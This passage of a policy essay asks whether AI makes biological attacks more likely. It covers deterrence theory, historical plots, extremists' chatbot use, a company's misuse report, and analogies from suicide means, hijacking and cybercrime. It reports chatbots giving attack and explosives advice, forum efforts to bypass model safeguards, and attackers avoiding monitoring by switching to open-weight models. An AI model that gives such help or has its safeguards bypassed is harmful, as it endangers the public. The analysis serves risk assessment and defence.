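| Lone actor who expects to survive | Depends on the chance of capture | Strong | Weak |
| Lone actor who expects to die | Almost none | Strong | Weak |

A state has territory, leaders and an economy to lose, so the threat of punishment should deter it well if its victims can prove who attacked them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that this proof may come late or remain in dispute. A state that expects to escape blame has less to fear. Denial does little to deter a state, because it can pay for laboratories and staff.

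The restraints that Jenkins listed, such as the fear of alienating sympathisers or provoking a crackdown, apply most to organised groups that need outside supporters. They do little to deter an isolated cult, whose members look only to one another for approval.

For a lone actor who expects to survive, the penalty is already close to the maximum, so deterrence depends on how likely he thinks capture is. Righetti cites research that found an average of 1,900 days between a lone actor's first preparation and his arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. These figures cover only people whom the police eventually caught, and nobody knows how much illegal work they did before their arrest. Other research he cites found that 76 percent of lone actors revealed something beforehand, but only about a quarter or fewer revealed specific plans.

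A lone actor who expects to die still has reason to fear arrest before the attack, because it would stop him. He has no reason to fear a trial, so police work deters him by denial rather than by punishment.

### What easier work changes

A tool that makes an attack easier raises the chance of success and reduces the effort, so it directly weakens only deterrence by denial. It doesn't shorten a prison sentence, protect a government from retaliation or make mass death more acceptable to a movement's supporters. The restraint on lone actors therefore weakens most, because denial is their main deterrent. States are less affected. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain relatively little from AI because they can already do so much, but warn that even a modest gain could matter when a state adds it to specialist staff and advanced facilities.

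Making an attack easier to prepare can also weaken the threat of punishment by giving police less time to discover the plot. Suppose police have a 2 percent chance of discovering a plot each month. Their chance of discovering it is about 22 percent over twelve months, but only about 8 percent over four. To get back to 22 percent in four months, they would need a monthly chance of about 6 percent. If far more people can carry out an attack, investigators also have more suspects to rule out afterwards.

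### Raising the risk of capture

As bioterrorism gets easier, defenders can partly compensate by using AI companies' records of what people ask. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to require AI developers to monitor misuse and report incidents, and to require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* selects seven strategies for their feasibility and likely impact, including checks on the digital records behind a DNA order and better methods for tracing an attack to its source. Tracing happens after an attack, so it mainly deters states and people who expect to survive.

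A bigger RAND plan followed in August 2026. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes its nine defences, which include pooling the warning signs that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies see separately. Pooling could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 10 million people use a model and 10 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 80 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 8 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, far too many to investigate. If a second, equally accurate check made independent mistakes, both would flag about 6 attackers and 1,000 innocent people. Real mistakes would overlap more, since a working virologist might look suspicious to everyone.

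Monitoring deters only people who know about it, and they can look for an unmonitored model, such as one with published weights. Monitoring will therefore tend to catch careless attackers and divert careful ones to unmonitored models. It deters careful attackers best when those models are clearly worse. Chan and colleagues identify insiders as another gap, because people with legitimate access can bypass identity and authorisation checks as well as monitoring.

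Evidence that enforcement changes attackers' behaviour is thin. Binder observes that the number of plots that ended before an attack rose and fell roughly in line with enforcement. But more policing uncovers more plots, so the police may have intercepted plotters without discouraging anyone. Binder also raises the possibility that a government might decide not to push plotters away from unconventional weapons if they would then turn to bombs, which are more likely to work. That could make sense for a crude poison plot, but hardly for a plot to spread a contagious disease.

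### Reducing what an attack can achieve

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that punishment and denial are no longer enough to deter biological attacks. They propose *deterrence by resilience*, which means detecting outbreaks early, responding fast and recovering quickly, so that attackers lose confidence that an attack will spread or bring them any advantage. They think this can work even when nobody can identify the attacker.

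In the decision rule, resilience reduces the value of success. With the numbers used earlier, someone who valued success at 100 needed a 0.20 chance to make an attempt worthwhile. If better preparation halves the expected deaths, and he cares only about deaths, the value falls to 50 and the chance he needs rises to 0.40. This would put off many people with moderate hopes, but it would hardly affect someone who valued success at 1,000, whose break-even chance would rise only from 0.02 to 0.04.

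For preparations to deter attackers, the attackers also have to believe they will work. A government can brief a rival state or stage public exercises, but a lone actor may remember only COVID-19, which killed at least 7 million people by official counts. A small outbreak may also be enough for someone who mainly wants to spread fear. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make a plausible argument for the deterrent effect but offer little evidence that past attackers paid attention to public health. Better preparation is worthwhile even if it deters no one, because it saves lives in natural outbreaks and attacks.

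*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens 2026, for Axios) reports that the RAND plan also counts preparedness as deterrence. The plan's other measures limit access to materials and dangerous information and look for signs of misuse. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI systems had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. The plan covers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic and concentrates on preventing a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give more weight to what happens after a release.

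RAND's team divided possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and the life sciences. According to ScholarPeer, the team found that defenders may be able to stop an untrained individual by cutting off information and materials, but mostly cannot stop a state programme this way and must deter it instead. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. These findings broadly agree with the table above if "deter" mainly means threatening punishment. A safeguard that makes a lone actor expect to fail may also deter him, even if its designers intended only to block him.

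The trade-off also explains why one defence cannot replace another. If a model supplies what an untrained person lacked, stronger threats against states do not replace the lost barrier. RAND's measures for lone actors could replace part of it, but not quickly or everywhere. Several of the nine defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

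### People bent on mass death

One objection is that deterrence stops people who were unlikely to start an epidemic anyway. Those most likely to start one already want to, and some of them don't fear prison, death or public disgust.

The usual reply is that even people who don't care about punishment want the attack to work. Suppose one of them values success at 100, expects to spend effort worth 10 and could gain 4 from another method. He needs a 14 percent chance of success to go ahead, and without interference he would have a 30 percent chance. A 50 percent risk of arrest before the attack lowers that to 15 percent, so he still goes ahead, but a 60 percent risk lowers it to 12 percent and he doesn't. An early arrest is also worse for him than a failed experiment, because after a failure he can still use a gun.

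The reply fits the finding that lone actors match their plans to their abilities, as well as the cases of plotters who abandoned unconventional weapons for conventional ones. The figures on leaks fit it less well. If three-quarters of lone actors reveal something about their plans, many are not trying hard to avoid arrest. Their carelessness makes them harder to deter, but it also makes it easier for monitoring to catch them. The objection is therefore strongest for someone who is patient, discreet and set on using disease, and who already has a good chance of success.

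It is hard to tell how many potential attackers are impossible to deter. Jenkins warned about analysts who start from a weakness, imagine a terrorist who would exploit it, and gradually come to treat the scenario as probable and even inevitable. The perfectly undeterrable attacker could be partly a product of that habit, but the record of attacks is too short to rule him out.

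## Checking the claim against past and recent plots

If the ability explanation is right, past cases should include people who wanted to carry out a biological attack but couldn't do the work, whereas there should be hardly any such people if the desire explanation is right. Few cases are known, so we can examine each one and ask who had the motive, what limited them, and whether easier access to knowledge would have changed their decision to try or only how far they got.

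| Case | Motive | Main limit | Would easier knowledge have changed whether they tried? | Would it have changed how far they got? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | To hasten an apocalypse | Hands-on skill and poor management | No | Probably, if it had replaced practical experience |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Mass killing for a political cause | Skill and time | Partly: a belief that the work was easy helped to start it | Possibly |
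| US anthrax letters, 2001 | Uncertain | The attacker's own choice, if the FBI is right | No | No |
| Alleged ricin plot, India, charged in 2026 | Mass poisoning for Islamic State, according to the charges | Arrest | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these cases was a lone actor's attempt to start an epidemic, which is the scenario Righetti models. He leaves anthrax and state programmes to separate analysis, so the historical cases bear on his estimates only by analogy.

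### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a state. Outsiders knew little about the programme for years because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had hurt people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later led a study, published by CNAS in 2011, that drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, sets out the lessons.

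The motive came from one man, Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, who began predicting an apocalypse in 1985. At first his followers were supposed to avert it, then to survive it, and finally to bring it about. Bleek thinks the last change was triggered by the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Others staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

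Asahara had practised acupuncture and massage and had no scientific training, but the head of his biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Aum had therefore already combined one person's wish to kill with other people's expertise, which is roughly what Amodei fears an AI model could do for a loner. Aum also had money, buildings and years to work. It released its biological material in and around Tokyo several times and apparently made nobody ill.

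Bleek and Danzig both attribute much of the failure to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn through practice or from a teacher and can hardly convey in writing. The virologist had little practical experience with the kind of organism the cult was using. Danzig said at the launch of the study that biology demands a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This is evidence against the idea that written instructions alone would have been enough. It is weaker evidence about a tool that answers questions during the work, because Aum had no such adviser for the skills it lacked.

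Aum was also badly run. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they moved from one project to the next with little patience for technical problems. Bleek concludes that the cult's bungling contributed about as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the task did. A more disciplined group might have got further with the same staff. He also thinks several later obstacles would have stopped Aum even if it had overcome the first ones, so help with any one stage would probably have changed little.

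The cult's reaction to setbacks fits the decision rule only in part. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. Fear of discovery restrained even an apocalyptic cult, but only until 1992, when Asahara revived the programme. Repeated failure didn't make him give up on mass killing. The cult had been developing chemical weapons alongside the biological ones, and eventually switched to the chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

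Aum was already an attacker, so easier access to knowledge would not have made it one, but it could have changed which weapon the cult relied on. If the biological work had gone better, Aum would have had less reason to switch to chemicals, and a count of attempts would not show that substitution.

Asahara concluded from the failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts.

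### Al-Qaeda's memo

A few years later, al-Qaeda believed similar warnings. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later became its leader, wrote a memo to the group's military chief about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies repeatedly warned how easily people could make them from readily available materials. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled, and he published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

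The memo is the best direct evidence that a belief about difficulty can change who tries. Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people and had bombed two American embassies in 1998, but by Zawahiri's account it had not seriously thought about these weapons before. The simple form of the decision rule misses this because it assumes an attacker has weighed every method, when in practice a method must first come to mind. News that AI makes biological weapons easy could therefore give people the idea, as well as raise their hopes of success.

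But one document can support only a limited conclusion. Al-Qaeda learned from the warnings both that the weapons were terrible and that they were easy to make, and the memo doesn't show which mattered more. A warning that stressed only the danger might have drawn the same interest. Zawahiri may also have been promoting the idea to a colleague who controlled the money.

Al-Qaeda's next steps suggest mild interest rather than a rush. Other files on the computer mention start-up funds of a few thousand dollars, while the 11 September 2001 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. The Commission also found that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a Californian university, spent several months trying to produce a biological agent in Afghanistan. He had not succeeded when the American invasion ended the work in late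 2001.

A capable adviser might have helped Sufaat get further in those months. But the group also needed a place to work undisturbed, and it lost that for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Its successful attack used hijacked aircraft, and al-Qaeda's leaders evidently saw biology as worth a small investment alongside a method they trusted more. A tool that convinced them the biological programme would work could have led them to put far more into it, so the attempt might have grown even though the number of groups attempting it stayed at one.

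### The 2001 letters and the alleged ricin plot

If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker, unlike Aum, was one of the few people who needed no help. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies review concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

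Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme to which he had devoted much of his career. The attacker warned of the danger in the letters, and in some told the reader to take an antibiotic. Neither the suggested motive nor the warnings fit an attempt to kill as many people as possible. On the FBI's account, the death toll stayed at five mainly because the attacker chose a limited attack, and easier access to knowledge would have made no difference.

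This case fits Amodei's selection effect and is often taken as support for it, since the one attack that killed people apparently came from an expert. It also shows that expertise and good character don't always go together, and that a background check on a laboratory worker can fail. But we can't infer from a single case whether a less skilled person with a stronger wish to kill was waiting for an easier method.

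In a recent case involving much cruder means, India's National Investigation Agency accused a doctor from Hyderabad and two men from Uttar Pradesh of planning a mass poisoning in public places with ricin, a plant toxin that does not spread from person to person. According to IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026), the charges filed in Ahmedabad allege that the men worked with Islamic State handlers abroad. The courts are still weighing the evidence.

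If the charges are true, the motive came from a movement that wanted many deaths, and police work stopped the plot. Jihadists had planned to use ricin before, in Britain in 2003 and in Cologne in 2018, but never did. People who are drawn to biology but have little laboratory skill may settle for a toxin because a contagious disease is out of reach. If so, lower barriers could make their plans more ambitious without creating new plotters. But they may just as well prefer a poison because they can aim it, in which case easier virology would not interest them.

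### What extremists have used chatbots for

None of the completed historical cases involved AI, so what extremists have done since chatbots arrived is a more direct test. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has tracked plots in Europe and North America. In ICCT's October 2026 paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, Thomas Renard and two colleagues report at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. They also analyse twelve violent plots in which the plotters got support from chatbots. The paper opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

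Other collections describe what plotters used the tools for. In Small Wars Journal's (2025) database of that year's plots and attacks, plotters asked about explosives and how to keep their plans secret, made pictures of the attack they had in mind, and talked through tactics. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* recounts two attacks that went ahead. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at school in May 2025. In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel.

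Both attacks were conventional, and AI probably did not affect whether either took place. A stabbing requires no technical knowledge. Livelsberger was a serving special forces soldier, so he had more relevant training than most people who might ask a chatbot the same questions. In cases like these, the chatbot may have sped up the planning or encouraged a hesitant person, but the attacker already had a workable method.

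A growing number of AI-assisted plots would not by itself show that AI leads more people to plot attacks. Suppose there are 100 violent plots every year, and the share involving a chatbot rises from 5 percent to 40 percent because everyone uses chatbots more. AI-assisted plots would rise from 5 to 40 with no change in the total. To show an effect on attempts, researchers would need evidence that the total had grown, or that particular plotters would have dropped the idea without the tool.

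The fullest account of an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both of its main factions had set up special units to question AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists trained selected members between 2023 and 2025. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

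The group used AI to identify captured equipment, strengthen its explosives and review its attacks. One former fighter recalled an operation in which 60 of 200 men died, and said the group had learned from AI that 20 men were sometimes enough. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another, who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. Even with plausible advice, the fighters still had to learn a physical skill, much as Aum's scientists had in the laboratory.

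Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled any attack that could not have happened otherwise. Former members may also exaggerate, or credit the tools with lessons the group learned in other ways. Even so, their accounts are detailed and contradict the belief that jihadists use AI mainly for propaganda.

Boko Haram's use of AI has stayed conventional, which is the important fact for judging who would try biological weapons. The decision rule predicts this when a tool also improves the alternatives. Boko Haram has massacred civilians for years, so the fear of losing local supporters, which Kempkey and colleagues also count as a barrier, can't be restraining it very strongly.

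Some former members also said in the interviews that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to the idea. Juelich sees this as a reason to take seriously the risk that terrorists will seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. The interviews at least show some interest within a group that, as far as anyone knows, has never made a serious attempt. The published accounts don't show whether difficulty held the group back.

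Tests by outsiders can't fill that gap. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, but those investigators had no wish to attack anyone.

The timing of the evidence also limits it. Juelich did her interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and much of what she heard concerned earlier models. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models. A plotter who ignored biology in 2024 may therefore have judged the tools of the time correctly, and his indifference is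 poor evidence of what he would do with a model that could help him.

### Trained scientists on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, also describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The company wrote that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of such potential misuse on its own platform.

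The people involved were working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic says, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Their work had possible medical uses as well as dangerous ones. The company separately reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The amount of help varied widely. In one case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another, a user had the much stronger Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. This saves a lot of time for someone with a laboratory and the training to use it, but it doesn't show that a novice could carry out the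 same project. Nor does it show whether AI draws in people who would not otherwise do such research, because these scientists were probably doing it anyway.

The researchers' motive is the hardest part to judge. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can determine from these cases how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. All the research concerned existing public health threats, and armed forces, including those of the United States, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. Before inferring a weapons programme, he would want to know the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and whether there was other evidence that the country had one.

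Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read Anthropic's report before it came out, was much less cautious. He told Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited weapons, and if they are, some of their scientists would surely want these tools. But the published cases do not establish that the scientists involved worked for such programs. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research in its most worrying case was meant for a weapon.

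The researchers' secrecy is only weak evidence that they are developing weapons. Anthropic does not offer its models in their countries, so weapons developers and ambitious virologists there would both have to hide their location to use Claude. One researcher wanted to keep the toxins in his progress reports vague, which is somewhat stronger evidence, though scientists also have other reasons to keep unpublished work secret.

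Scientists in a state weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A state can supply the motive while its scientists supply only the skill, so the idea that few trained biologists want to kill people offers little reassurance about states, and was never meant to. It still matters for lone actors, who must have a motive of their own.

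Anthropic uses the cases to argue that companies should check who their users are and offer the strongest biological tools only through programmes for trusted researchers. It does not treat them as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Anthropic sells those tools, so it has an interest in how such rules turn out, but its conclusion follows reasonably from its evidence. If companies can't tell a person's intent from a technical question, they have to rely more on who is asking.

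### Attempts that leave no trace

The known cases are an unrepresentative sample of the people who have considered biological weapons, and much of the evidence came to light by accident. Aum released its material in 1990 without the authorities noticing. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If Aum had stopped before it turned to sarin, its biological programme, the largest known outside a state, might never have been discovered. Zawahiri's memo came to light because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it.

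Some people record an interest in biological weapons and go no further. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, had recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, and his interest is known only from that document. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. Breivik may have concluded that biological weapons were too difficult for him, or he may have preferred the methods he used.

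An invented example shows why this matters for forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people consider a biological attack, 900 dismiss it as too hard, and 100 begin. Of those 100, 70 give up unnoticed, police arrest 20, and 10 release something. Eight of the releases harm nobody and escape notice, so historians know of 22 cases. Now suppose that in a second population only 100 people consider an attack and all of them begin, with the same results, so historians again know of 22 cases. If a tool then leads one in ten of those who dismissed the idea to begin, it adds 90 attempts in the first population and none in the second.

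Better policing or better archives would make the count of people who began a plot more complete, and could raise the 22 towards 100 in both populations. The two populations would still look alike, so it is risky to turn counts of known plots into a yearly rate.

The record of known plots can mislead in both directions. Police and prosecutors sometimes describe a crude poison plot as bioterrorism when it could never have killed many people, and charges may fail in court. Analysts who count every such case will exaggerate the number of people seeking mass death, even while they miss others who tried seriously and failed in private. A success would also be much harder to miss than a failure, so the known cases make biological attacks look more effective than they have been, which may influence a would-be attacker who studies them.

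Interviews can recover some of what is missing. Danzig's team learned about failed work from prisoners whom the police had barely questioned about it, and Juelich heard from former members of Boko Haram about weapons the group had considered. Both could find witnesses because there had been an organisation whose members were later in prison or willing to talk. Someone who thought about using disease, told no one and gave up after an evening's reading has no such group through which researchers could trace him, and he is the person whose decision a better tool is most likely to change.

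## Comparing other harms that became easier or harder to commit

Biological attacks are too rare to show how difficulty affects attempts, but some other harmful acts are common enough to count. When one of these became easier or harder to commit, researchers could see whether people gave up, switched methods or carried on. This section includes suicide because it has some of the best data on access to a method. The comparison is only about access, since people in a suicidal crisis are not like terrorists.

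| Case | Change in access | Change in the harm | Displacement to other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas, England and Wales, 1960s | A common method disappeared | Gas suicides down 83 percent, all suicides down 33 percent | About 8 percent on these figures, more on others |
| Hijacking, from 1973 | Airports screened every passenger | New attempts down about 61 percent | Roughly one for one among international terrorists |
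| Vehicle attacks, since 2013 | Almost none, but the idea spread | Slow rise, with clusters | Unknown |
| Computer crime, 2022–2026 | AI joined a stock of ready-made tools | Existing offenders did more, with few signs of capable newcomers | Unknown |

### Toxic gas in British homes

In 1960 the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and many people used it to end their lives. Over the next decade or so, the industry switched to non-toxic gas for reasons unrelated to suicide. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicides from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. Suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups a great deal. Kreitman thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern.

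Estimates of displacement to other methods vary widely. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that between 1962–63 and 1970–71, gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 8.65 per 100,000 (from 10.4 to 1.75) and all suicides fell by 8 (from 24.15 to 16.15). Other methods therefore offset only about 8 percent of the fall in gas suicides. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but all suicides fell by only 0.94, an offset of about 77 percent. The review also includes an estimate that suicides by other methods rose 28 percent in England and Wales, which suggests more displacement there than the 8 percent offset does.

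Some of that rise might have happened anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980. If unemployment was pushing up suicide generally, detoxifying the gas saved more lives than the totals suggest. According to *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, gas suicides fell in all 13 countries studied, while suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed level in three. Partial displacement seems common, but it varies too much for an analyst to assume a standard figure.

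AI would make an attack easier, so cases in which a harm became easier to commit are more relevant. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which a new suicide method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9. With men and women counted separately in each period, the overall suicide rate rose in five of the six series. Most of the deaths by new methods therefore added to the total instead of replacing deaths by older methods.

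But deaths can rise without any rise in attempts. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that suicides in Samoa rose after a highly toxic pesticide arrived and fell after a ban, while suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. Access changed how often an attempt was fatal and apparently had little effect on how many people made one. Estimating the attempt rate for bioterrorism requires separating these two effects, but most of the suicide evidence can't do so because it counts only deaths.

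### Metal detectors and hijacking

Hijacking data include attempts. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, found 303 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, when a hijacker could usually buy a ticket and board without any check. The United States began screening every passenger in January 1973, and many other countries followed.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used the time between hijacking attempts to estimate how each policy changed their rate. After the measures of early 1973, the rate was about 61 percent lower worldwide and about 80 percent lower for flights from the United States. In an earlier study they cite, the economist William Landes estimated that without the new measures there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place.

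The decline in hijackings can't be attributed to metal detectors alone. Within about a month, the United States also put police at passenger checkpoints and agreed with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers, and the statistics can't separate the effects of the three measures. Hijacking had also become more dangerous for the hijackers. Jenkins and Butterworth count no deaths among the 225 hijackers of 1968 and 1969, but 21 among the 120 hijackers of 1972.

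Imitation may have made the effect larger. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts became more likely after several successes close together. They also cite a study by Robert Holden, who found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to about two more attempts, while failures led to none. If 30 percent of attempts succeed, roughly the rate Dugan and colleagues estimate for American flights before 1973, each attempt leads to an average of 0.6 more, and each original attempt results in a total of 2.5, including itself. At their later success rate of 5 percent, the total falls to about 1.1. This calculation is rough because it applies Holden's figure for ransom cases to all hijackings, but it shows how an obstacle that lowers the success rate can prevent attempts by people who never encounter it.

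Terrorists matter most here, but the evidence on them is weaker. Dugan and colleagues found a statistically significant fall only in hijackings without a terrorist motive. Their central estimate for terrorist hijackings is a fall of 47 percent, but with only 123 cases, the margin of error runs from a fall of 76 percent to a rise of 17 percent. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't support some readers' conclusion that terrorists ignored the new measures.

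Terrorists who gave up hijacking often seem to have switched to other kinds of attack. Using data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that such complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review of five studies in which airport security prevented about 6 hijackings per period and added about 7 other attacks, with no significant change in the total. These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Public Safety Canada, in its summary of the same research, says there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

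The replacement attacks can also be worse. The US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but more deaths.

### Vehicle attacks

Most adults have the skill to drive a vehicle into a crowd, and many already own one. If difficulty were the main barrier to mass violence, such attacks should be common. Jenkins and Butterworth count 156 between 2013 and mid-2025, about twelve a year, in a group of wealthy countries with a combined population of more than a billion. They exclude road rage and attacks on people the driver knew.

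Access to vehicles barely changed over this period, and the earliest attack they found dates from 1964. But awareness of the method did change. In an earlier research brief, Jenkins and Butterworth note that in 2010 jihadists began urging their followers to use vehicles, and that attacks in Europe then surged between 2016 and 2018. Attacks come in clusters, which suggests imitation, but they have not multiplied as hijackings did. Since 2013 the number of ideological attacks in these countries has been roughly flat, while other attacks have increased slightly. It is unclear how many of the drivers would otherwise have used a gun or a knife.

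Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that fear of death or prison keeps the number down. About 27 percent of the attackers in their database died, close to the risk they give for a British infantryman in the First World War trenches. This fear may explain part of the difference from hijacking, whose perpetrators in the late 1960s often avoided prison. But many people who carry out mass violence expect to die, so a lack of desire to attack probably explains much of the difference too.

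Easy access to vehicles mostly attracts angry people who act on impulse, but the few attackers who plan cause most of the deaths. Passenger Transport's *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* reports that rented vehicles, a sign of planning, are used in 7 percent of attacks in developed countries but account for more than 60 percent of deaths. TRENDS Group's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks*, which also counts attacks on people the driver knew, lists domestic violence and arguments among the main motives.

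### Ready-made tools in computer crime

Computer crime once required expertise. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools in the 1980s. In the 1990s, beginners started to use other people's tools without understanding them. Sellers later turned the tools into services, and criminal businesses could then hire low-paid staff with almost no technical skill. Participation grew, but the tools don't account for all of the growth, because the spread of the internet also brought in many more people.

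Chatbots therefore arrived in a field where a beginner could already buy or copy most of what he needed. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI mainly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got much less from it than from ready-made scripts, and often couldn't tell why the code failed. Many also valued the company of other hackers and didn't want to learn from a machine. A further sample, up to July 2026, showed much wider use of AI for coding but the same complaints from newcomers.

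From late 2024, forum users complained that methods for bypassing the models' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this difficulty discouraged large-scale misuse, although it does not stop a motivated attacker.

Open forums give a partial view because professional groups work in private, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. A case from South Korea in October 2026 shows what the forums could miss. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), police accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. The Korean newspaper report *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) presented the case as proof that anyone can now hack, because the alleged ringleader had no degree in computing.

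He already had hacking experience, though. He had taught himself to hack and had carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. The thefts began in September 2025, almost a year before he adopted AI agents. He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, compared with about 30 in the previous year, which raised his monthly rate more than fifteenfold. If the police account is right, AI made an existing offender far more productive.

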